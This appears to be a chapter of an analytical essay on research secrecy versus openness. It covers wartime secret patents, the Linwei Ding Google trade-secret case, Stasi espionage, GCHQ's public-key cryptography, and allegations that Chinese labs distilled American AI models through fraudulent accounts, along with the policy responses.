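If openness brings returns, secrecy should reduce them. The clearest historical evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses the fact that the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once, in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for only months.

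Among companies without wartime government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after allowing for the same difference among ordinary patents. The gap came mostly from citations by inventions filed three or four years after the secret one, and then faded. Gross calls this a lost generation of follow-on invention. Other inventors did build on the secret ideas, but they started late.

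Companies with a large share of their patent applications under secrecy orders also became less likely to patent in the same fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without government contracts. Secrecy hurt sales too. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

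The secrecy orders did keep the technology hidden. New technical words from secret patents did not become much more common in other patents and in books until 1945, when the orders ended.

A lab that chooses secrecy today is in a much better position than these companies were. The wartime orders withheld patent rights and could stop a company from selling its invention, whereas OpenAI can keep a training method secret and still sell the model. The retreat from affected fields and the missing Du Pont products are therefore weak evidence about the effects of voluntary secrecy. The loss of follow-on invention is more relevant, but Gross found it only in citations from other inventors, not in companies' citations of their own secret patents. The owners seem to have kept building on their inventions while everyone else had to wait.

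## Theft, espionage and state collection of open research

A state that wants a foreign lab's knowledge can do more than wait for the lab's next paper. It can read what is already public, recruit people who know the rest, and steal files. Each source fills gaps that the others leave:

- Open literature explains a method and shows that it works. It is cheap and legal to collect, but authors leave out much of what a builder needs.
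- Recruited people bring tacit knowledge. An engineer who has spent years on a system knows which parts caused trouble and which published details hardly matter.
- Stolen files contain specifics that a company never meant to release, such as chip designs, source code and settings. Without skilled people, they may be close to useless.

Analysts who know the open literature well can see what is missing from it. This helps recruiters decide whom to approach and spies decide what to steal.

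Suppose a team must settle 100 design questions to reproduce a computing system, and each takes a month to work out. Published papers answer 60 of them, a former employee another 20, and stolen files another 15. The team has five months of work left if it has all three sources, and 85 if it has only the stolen files. The theft saves 15 months either way, but it brings the team close to a working system only when combined with the other sources. Publication can therefore make theft more attractive. It can also make theft unnecessary, since a team doesn't need to steal what has already been published, so the overall effect could be more espionage or less.

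### China's system for collecting foreign research

*China's STI Operations* (2021), by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most detailed public account of a state systematically collecting open research. It describes a network of Chinese institutes for "science and technology intelligence" that collect foreign papers, patents, conference proceedings and technical standards, then index and analyse them for researchers, companies and officials. The central one, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, dates from 1956. Others serve particular provinces, industries and the military.

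Hannas and Chang argue that China turns first to open sources for information about foreign technology, whereas American intelligence agencies treat them as a supplement to secrets. A 1991 Chinese textbook on defence intelligence, by Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, estimated that open sources could meet 80% or more of intelligence needs, with satellites, eavesdropping and agents supplying the rest. The figure is a rule of thumb for the amount of information, not its value, and the rest might include the information that decides whether a weapon works.

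Much of the institutes' work is the work of a good technical library. The Chinese word *qingbao* can mean "information" or "intelligence", so an office's name is poor evidence of whether it employs librarians or spies.

*China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019), an earlier CSET paper by Hannas and Chang, lists many other routes, including investment in foreign companies, research laboratories abroad, start-up contests and programmes that recruit overseas scientists. Many of these are legal. The US Department of Justice describes the recruitment programmes as offering salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who pass on knowledge from abroad. But universities everywhere offer salaries and laboratories to recruits, and joining such a programme is not evidence of theft. Between 2018 and 2022, the department's China Initiative charged several academics over allegedly hidden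 ties to China. Some of the cases collapsed, including that of Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, against whom prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022.

This is good evidence that China collects foreign research on a large scale, but there is much less evidence about what the collection has produced. Hannas and Chang work mostly from Chinese-language documents, which show what the institutes gather and what their managers hope to achieve, and agencies that want funding have a strong incentive to present themselves as useful. A proper test of the collection's effect would compare projects that received a lot of material from the institutes with similar projects that received little, but no public records would allow this.

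It is also unclear how much the institutes add in AI. Most Chinese AI researchers can read English and download a paper the day it appears. In the two-lab model, these researchers would have a high *a* without state help. Analysts probably contribute more when the material is obscure or when a non-specialist official has to choose which projects to fund.

Recruitment is the only part of the system whose results have been measured reasonably well. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) studied China's Young Thousand Talents programme, which brought early-career scientists home from abroad. The recruits were generally strong researchers, though below the very top. After returning, they published more than comparable scientists who stayed overseas, mostly as heads of research groups. The programme therefore seems to have worked, and better funding and larger teams could explain the gain. But the study measured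 published papers, which foreigners could also read, so it doesn't show a one-way flow.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

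The trade secrets concerned the supercomputers Google uses to train and run its models. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the designs of Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a network card for fast communication between machines. Google has published papers about these chips since 2017, so an outsider could already learn roughly how they worked, but the files contained much more detail.

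Ding had begun talking to a Chinese start-up about becoming its chief technology officer by about June 2022. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, while still at Google. That November he pitched it in Beijing at an event run by the investment firm MiraclePlus (The Wire China, 2026). He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China's computing infrastructure reach the international level. In December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and less than two weeks later he resigned.

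On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a former Google AI engineer, on all 14 counts. He faced one count of stealing trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. According to a defence motion summarised in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), the jurors found that the government had failed to prove 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets, so the convictions rested on the other 15.

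The two offences differ in whom the thief means to help. For theft of trade secrets, it is enough that Ding meant to benefit himself or his company. Economic espionage also requires that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

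Timing was a problem for the espionage counts. Ding finished uploading the files in April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September onwards. Prosecutors replied that the December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria told them they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

On 20 August, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He found only that, by late 2023, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria also called the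 theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

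The State Department then sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus on 19 October. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The listing in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) blocks the MiraclePlus funds' property under American jurisdiction and prohibits almost all transactions with them apart from importing goods. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

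The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### What the stolen files were worth

The case shows that a large company can lose closely held technical detail to one employee using ordinary software. Ding kept uploading for nearly a year. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyers said more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents and that some had no confidentiality notice. They argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets, but this argument failed for at least some of the documents. Whatever its legal significance, wider access makes theft more likely. If each employee had a one in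 100,000 chance of stealing a document in a given year, a document open to 160,000 people would have about an 80% chance of being stolen that year, compared with 0.1% for one open to 100 people.

There is no public evidence that a rival gained anything. Prosecutors' experts testified that the files would let Ding skip large parts of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years. The defence said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Both could be true, because the experts were describing what the files made possible. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that his lawyers, in asking for home confinement, cited the judge's finding that he had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of launching his company.

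This roughly fits the idea of absorptive capacity. Ding had the public papers, his own experience and the stolen details, but not a large engineering team or the money to manufacture chips. The same files might have been far more useful to an established chip designer.

The sanctions don't change this assessment. The State Department said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft, and that wording would cover a company that took part but gained nothing.

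The case is also only weak evidence that stolen AI secrets are worthless. Ding resigned soon after downloading the files, and prosecutors charged him in March 2024, so he had little time to use them. Thefts that reach court may be unusually clumsy, since a competent thief who quietly passed files to a capable lab might never be prosecuted.

### East German espionage and productivity

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) is the best study that measures the effect of stolen knowledge. It estimates how much East German industry gained from the information that informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989.

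Economists have been able to study espionage by the Stasi, the East German security service, because its foreign intelligence arm kept a database of what its sources sent home. The entries recorded when information arrived, who supplied it and what it was about. The service destroyed most of its paper files after the Berlin Wall fell, but an archivist later decoded surviving copies of the database. Economists studying espionage almost never have records like these.

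Glitz and Meyersson matched the information to industrial sectors and looked at each sector's total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. In its usual form:

output = A × capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

Here A is TFP and α reflects how much capital matters to output. A chemical plant that gets more product from the same workers and machines, for example by using a better process, has a higher A. If espionage worked, East German TFP should have risen relative to West German TFP in the sectors and years that received more information.

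Central planning and Western trade embargoes held back the whole East German economy, so comparing national totals couldn't isolate the effect of spying. Comparing sectors does this much better, though not perfectly. East Germany began an expensive microelectronics programme in 1977, and if its spies concentrated on industries that were also getting more money, some of the apparent effect of espionage could be due to that funding.

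Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity (TFP) would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. This is a relative reduction, so if East German TFP was, for example, 50% of the West German level, it would have been about 43% without espionage. Over 20 years, the difference amounts to roughly 0.7% a year of extra productivity growth relative to the West, which is a lot for a single government activity.

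Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, which is a reason not to judge thefts, including Ding's theft of 14,000 pages, by their page count.

The gains were especially large in sectors that were already closer to the West German frontier. Absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge, would explain this pattern well. A plant with nearly the right equipment and experienced engineers may need only a missing formula or setting, while a backward sector may be unable to use what it receives. As an invented example, suppose one sector is 30% behind the frontier and can absorb half of the missing knowledge, while another is 70% behind and can absorb a tenth. The first makes up 15 percentage points and the second only 7. In Gan's model, by contrast, copying closes a fixed share of the gap, so the most backward sectors would gain most.

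This also suggests that theft is most dangerous between AI labs that are already close in capability. Unlike Ding's start-up, a lab four months behind the leader has the staff and systems to use a stolen training method almost at once.

East Germany nevertheless stayed far behind. In the example above, two decades of spying reduced the productivity gap from 57 points to 50, or by about an eighth. Stolen documents could not replace the precision machinery and pure materials that embargoes kept out, a problem Soviet factories also had when they copied Western chips. Managers in a planned economy had little to gain from disrupting production to introduce a new process. West German companies also kept improving, so some of what the spies sent was out of date by the time a factory could use it.

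East German engineers could also read Western journals and patents throughout this period, so the estimate is for what espionage added to the open literature. East Germany was secretive and had both that literature and an excellent spy service, yet it still did not catch up. This is evidence against the idea that one-way access is enough by itself. It is weaker evidence against the worry about China today, because China has a much larger economy and strong AI research of its own.

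### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

A secretive organisation can also lose a lead to people who publish. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography several years before academics did, but kept it secret until December 1997.

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key first, and distributing keys safely was a huge expense for armed forces. In a report of January 1970, GCHQ's James Ellis showed that sharing a key was unnecessary in principle. Part of his inspiration was a wartime Bell Labs paper about protecting telephone calls. It proposed that the listener add noise to the line, which the listener could subtract but an eavesdropper couldn't. Ellis realised that the sender needed no secret if the recipient helped to encrypt the message, but he had no practical way to do this.

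Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a method of public-key encryption in 1973. In a small example, the recipient chooses two prime numbers, 5 and 7, and publishes only their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 35, which is 18. The recipient raises 18 to the 11th power, again takes the remainder after dividing by 35, and gets 2.

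The secret exponent is 11, because 11 × 35 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12, the lowest common multiple of 5 − 1 and 7 − 1. Finding it this way requires knowing the two primes. Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7, but splitting the product of two very large primes was far beyond the computers of the time. In 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

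In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and a key exchange method like Williamson's. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced the system now called RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. None of them knew about the British work.

GCHQ could read everything that academic cryptographers published and shared none of its own work. It had a high *a* in the two-lab model, yet its lead lasted only between six and seven years on the basic idea and three or four on a working method. It did little with that lead, partly because the calculations were slow on 1970s computers and partly because it was unsure how far to trust such a new method. After 1976 a growing number of outsiders tested the published systems and found uses for them. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote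 a message. GCHQ's inventors seem to have missed this use, which later became as important as secrecy.

GCHQ still knew as much as the academics, because it could adopt anything they published, but it lost its exclusive advantage and the chance to shape the field. As an intelligence agency, it may not have minded much, since it had no products to sell and good reason to keep strong codes away from its targets. An AI company that kept a major method secret while others turned it into products would have lost far more.

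Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years, more than twice as long as GCHQ's lead on the basic idea of public-key cryptography. It is a way to attack codes by comparing how pairs of slightly different messages come out. IBM researchers knew of it in 1974, when they were designing a government encryption standard, and kept it secret after discussions with the National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found the technique independently and published it in 1990. In 1994 IBM's Don Coppersmith explained that disclosure would have weakened the American advantage over other countries in cryptography. Historians can compare only secrets that eventually came out, so the known cases probably make secret leads look shorter than they are.

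## What passes between closed American labs and open Chinese ones

If a secretive AI lab sells access to its model, competitors can collect the model's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic and OpenAI say that Chinese competitors do this, and Anthropic says they do it on a huge scale. But the same competitors publish far more than the American labs do, including the weights of models close to the frontier, and American researchers can read and download all of it.

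Knowledge therefore moves both ways, but each side gets something different. A technical report explains a method, which helps another lab build its next model. A model's answers help another lab give its own model the skill they demonstrate, but they don't explain how the original developer produced that skill.

### Methods that Chinese labs have published

DeepSeek's method of scoring groups of answers in reinforcement learning, described earlier, is called GRPO. The company also published multi-head latent attention in its May 2024 paper on the model DeepSeek-V2. As a language model writes, it keeps a set of numbers for every earlier word to refer back to, and in long conversations these numbers take up a lot of expensive memory. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of them and expands it when needed. DeepSeek-V2 used 93.3% less of this memory than the company's previous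 large model, so the same space could hold the numbers for about 15 times as much text.

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, took an American idea and published improvements to it. Muon is an optimiser, a rule for adjusting a model's weights after each step of training. The American researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators published it in 2024 after testing it on small models, and Jordan then joined OpenAI. In February 2025 Moonshot reported changes that made Muon work at larger scale, where it needed about half the computing power of the standard optimiser. In even larger models some internal scores grew out of control, so Moonshot added a step that shrinks the responsible weights whenever a score passes a limit, and described it in its July 2025 report on Kimi K2. OpenAI could read both reports for free, but nobody outside the company knows whether it used the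 improvements.

Methods like these can be worth more to a lab that reads about them than to the lab that published them. A method that cuts training costs by 20% saves $20 million for a lab that spends $100 million on training and $200 million for one that spends $1 billion. The United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in 2025 and China 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

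### American use of Chinese research

The easiest American users to identify are companies that publish their own work. In 2025 NVIDIA trained its Llama-Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and used GRPO. It built another family, OpenReasoning-Nemotron, from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models and more answers from R1.

In March 2026, the American coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this after a user noticed an identifier that named the base model. A Cursor employee said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to make the finished model. Even so, starting from Kimi K2.5 saved Cursor a lot of computing, since it would otherwise have had to train a base model itself.

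Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was training a new model partly on the outputs of other companies' open models, including Qwen. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) claims more broadly that American frontier labs distil both their own models and Chinese open-weight ones.

For the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, any use of Chinese methods is an inference. Their researchers can certainly read the papers, and it would be odd if they ignored them. But they don't adopt everything. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, outsiders could see that it used an older way of saving memory than DeepSeek's. (It was a fairly small model, and OpenAI's best ones may differ.)

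There is also less evidence about what American labs learn from Chinese ones than about the reverse. An American lab can count the requests it traces to a Chinese competitor because they pass through its own servers, but nobody can track how American labs use a paper or a set of weights after downloading it. The public record therefore probably understates how much American labs learn from Chinese ones, compared with the reverse.

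American officials used to worry more about China using American open weights. When the White House was consulting on open models after its October 2023 order on AI, CSET listed the risk that China could adapt American models with far less computing power than it would need to train its own. This happened to some extent when DeepSeek built some of the small versions of R1 on Meta's Llama. But by 2026 the strongest open weights were Chinese, and American start-ups were saving money on training by adapting them.

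### Why Chinese labs publish

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage. He thought a company's lasting strength was in its staff and what they learned together, and that publishing earned respect and helped attract talented people. This is close to the argument that a company gains more from publishing than its rivals do.

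Chinese labs also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can profit when customers run free Qwen models on its machines. Many foreign companies don't want to send their data to a Chinese company's servers, and downloadable weights let them run the model on their own machines. A lab short of chips can also reach many more users if other companies host its models. These advantages would exist even if the labs got no research back from publishing.

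They also fit the result of Mladenovic and colleagues' game, in which trailing labs have more reason to be open than leaders do. If that holds in practice, Chinese labs may publish less as they catch up. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed, such as Qwen3-Max in 2025 and Qwen3.6-Plus in 2026, while releasing the weights of smaller ones. Moonshot was still releasing the weights of its best model in November 2026.

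### How distillation works

Distillation became widely known through a 2015 paper by three Google researchers: Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who later complained that OpenAI was keeping up by reading Google's papers. The basic procedure is:

1. Developers choose prompts that exercise the skill they want, for example a few thousand programming problems.
2. A strong "teacher" model answers them, ideally showing its reasoning.
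3. The developers discard bad answers. They can run the code, compare a result with a known solution, or have another model grade it.
4. They train a "student" model to produce the remaining answers when it sees the same prompts.

In the last step, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where a token is a word or part of a word, and p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. If that probability is 0.2, the token adds 1.6 to the loss. If training raises it to 0.8, the token adds only 0.2.

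The 2015 method gave the student more information, because it used the teacher's probabilities for every option. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%. A developer that owns the teacher can train the student on all three numbers. A customer usually sees only one word, perhaps "cat", and would need many samples to learn that "dog" was also a good choice. Distilling a competitor's model is therefore less efficient than distilling one's own.

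A 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University followed this procedure quite closely, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples, which they could reuse without paying OpenAI again.

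The student doesn't get the teacher's architecture, training data or training code. It also doesn't reliably learn skills that the prompts never exercised, although reasoning seems to carry over to some extent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or computer-security abilities even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. Anthropic also says that its safeguards against misuse don't transfer.

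The student also has to be a capable model already, which takes a lot of computing power and separate training. Once it can do what the teacher does, it has little left to learn from pure imitation. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for more advanced companies to make breakthroughs.

Besides supplying answers, a teacher model can write new problems or grade the student model's own attempts, which lets the student train by reinforcement learning instead of by copying answers. "Distillation" is therefore a rather loose name for everything that American labs complain about.

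### The allegations against Chinese labs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models, in breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, which got most of the public attention.

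Anthropic said it had caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had published a paper on the new model, it would hardly have helped MiniMax so quickly.

OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, according to Just Security.

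By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. It gave counts for five of them, which were much larger than the earlier ones. The daily averages below assume that each lab was active throughout the period.

| Lab | Exchanges (at least) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
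| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek accounted for about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had reported for it in February. Better detection could explain some of the increase.

An exchange also does not necessarily become a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. Z.ai used many of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research and infrastructure, work that paying customers use Claude for every day.

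It is hard to say how much any of this improved the Chinese models. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 useful tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. But labs use such data mainly in the last stages of training, where a little good material makes a big difference. Anthropic found large gains in its experiments from fewer exchanges than these labs had collected.

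Anthropic competes with these companies, and it used the February allegations to argue for the strict limits it favours on chip exports to China. Outsiders can't check the account records behind its claims, though the accusations from OpenAI and Google make it less likely that Anthropic invented or badly misread the pattern.

The American government went further on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

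The advisory is weak evidence for the word "core". The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the labs badly wanted the outputs but not how much of their models' ability came from them. The advisory also seems to contain mistakes. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the list is little evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original R1, which caused most of the alarm.

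### Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. Xinhua's report doesn't name the companies, but NVIDIA would fit. The foreign ministry dismissed the US advisory on distillation as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

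The comparison with NVIDIA is only partly fair. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly allowed others to train models on its outputs, while Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude's outputs without permission and doesn't offer Claude in China. But this is a difference in permission, and NVIDIA's model learns from R1's answers in the same way that Kimi learns from Claude's.

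When the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek denied training the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model included some text generated by other AI models, which is hard for any developer to avoid.

Some critics accuse the American labs of hypocrisy because they trained their models on other people's writing without asking. Fortune (2026), in its coverage of the February allegations, noted that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The critics' complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it is irrelevant to whether the Chinese labs gained an advantage.

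### What Chinese documents show

The Reuters investigation of November 2026 is useful because it doesn't depend on American companies' records. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne, they concluded that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

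Several of the papers describe the process openly. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then using the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

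These uses are fairly modest, since GPT-4o was nearly two years old by February 2026 and the students were small models. The American allegations concern attempts to copy the newest models. The documents are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but weaker evidence about how the leading Chinese models got so good. The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but AsiaOne reports that its documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

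An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Even if a government forbids its weapons laboratories to publish, a foreign military may still train its systems on the outputs of a chatbot that a company sells to the public.

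### The delays of November 2026

If Chinese labs depend heavily on American outputs, they should slow down when they lose access to them. Something like this happened in late 2026. After OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil, Reuters reported on 26 November that Chinese labs were running late (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

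Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Another person said safeguards had slowed Moonshot too, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot had reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

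The United States tightened its limits on chips at almost the same time, which prevents a clean test. Chinese labs had been renting American chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply American chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026).

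The timing helps a little to separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the chip rule. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year but still had training to finish in late November. The chip rule took effect on the 19th, so it can't explain much of that delay. The safeguards, together with the usual causes of delay in large projects, may have set the model back by up to a month or so. The chip rule accounts for the longer delays, which are still forecasts. It could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027.

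The comparison is unfair, although it suggests that chips matter more than distillation. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of foreign chips, while the safeguards only made distillation harder, and Moonshot could still turn to Google and Meta. The delays from the safeguards therefore reflect the effect of losing easy access to two companies' models, not of losing all American outputs.

It is also too early to see the full effect. In the earlier example from Gan's model, the follower settles about 5.7 months behind the leader. If new safeguards halved the rate at which it closes the gap by copying, the lag would eventually double to about 11 months, but it would grow by only about 9 days in the first month and reach only around 8.4 months after a year. In November, a lab that depended heavily on copying would therefore look much the same as one that barely used it.

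Limits on chips and on access to American models' answers probably make each other worse. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to Chinese developers because they could reuse the result of one expensive query, which matters most to a lab with few chips. A lab that loses access to those answers, in turn, needs more chips for trial and error. There may therefore be no correct way to work out how much of the delay each limit causes.

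All of this comes from a handful of anonymous people, and staff at a company that is running late have reason to blame American policy. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week, and says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match others three or four times its size. If that is even roughly true, Z.ai found a partial way around both problems by itself.

The next year should provide a better comparison. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips, while Constantin reports that Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models. Both companies face the same safeguards against distillation. If Moonshot falls much further behind than Z.ai, the chip rule is the likelier cause. If both slow down by a similar amount, distillation would look more important. The comparison would still be rough, because by Anthropic's count Moonshot had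 also used Claude more in total.

### Kimi K3 and the charge of free-riding

The argument intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built models on "theft". Fedasiuk recounts that, the next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform for copying Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model.

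The September advisory repeated that Moonshot had taken significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic's own report from the same month is hard to reconcile with that claim. It says the campaigns Anthropic had attributed to particular labs since February targeted its Opus models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up because of the safeguards. Anthropic may have left things out, but for now the government's statements are most of the evidence for a link between Fable and K3.

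The case that China is free-riding is mainly about money. American labs spend billions of dollars on training and hope to earn it back from subscriptions and API fees. A lab that distils their models avoids part of that expense. If it then gives away the weights, customers have less reason to pay the American lab, which has less to spend on the next model. Just Security compares this to a subsidy that American developers pay to the world AI market. In this account, a secretive American lab loses to a Chinese lab that publishes, which is the reverse of the usual worry about openness.

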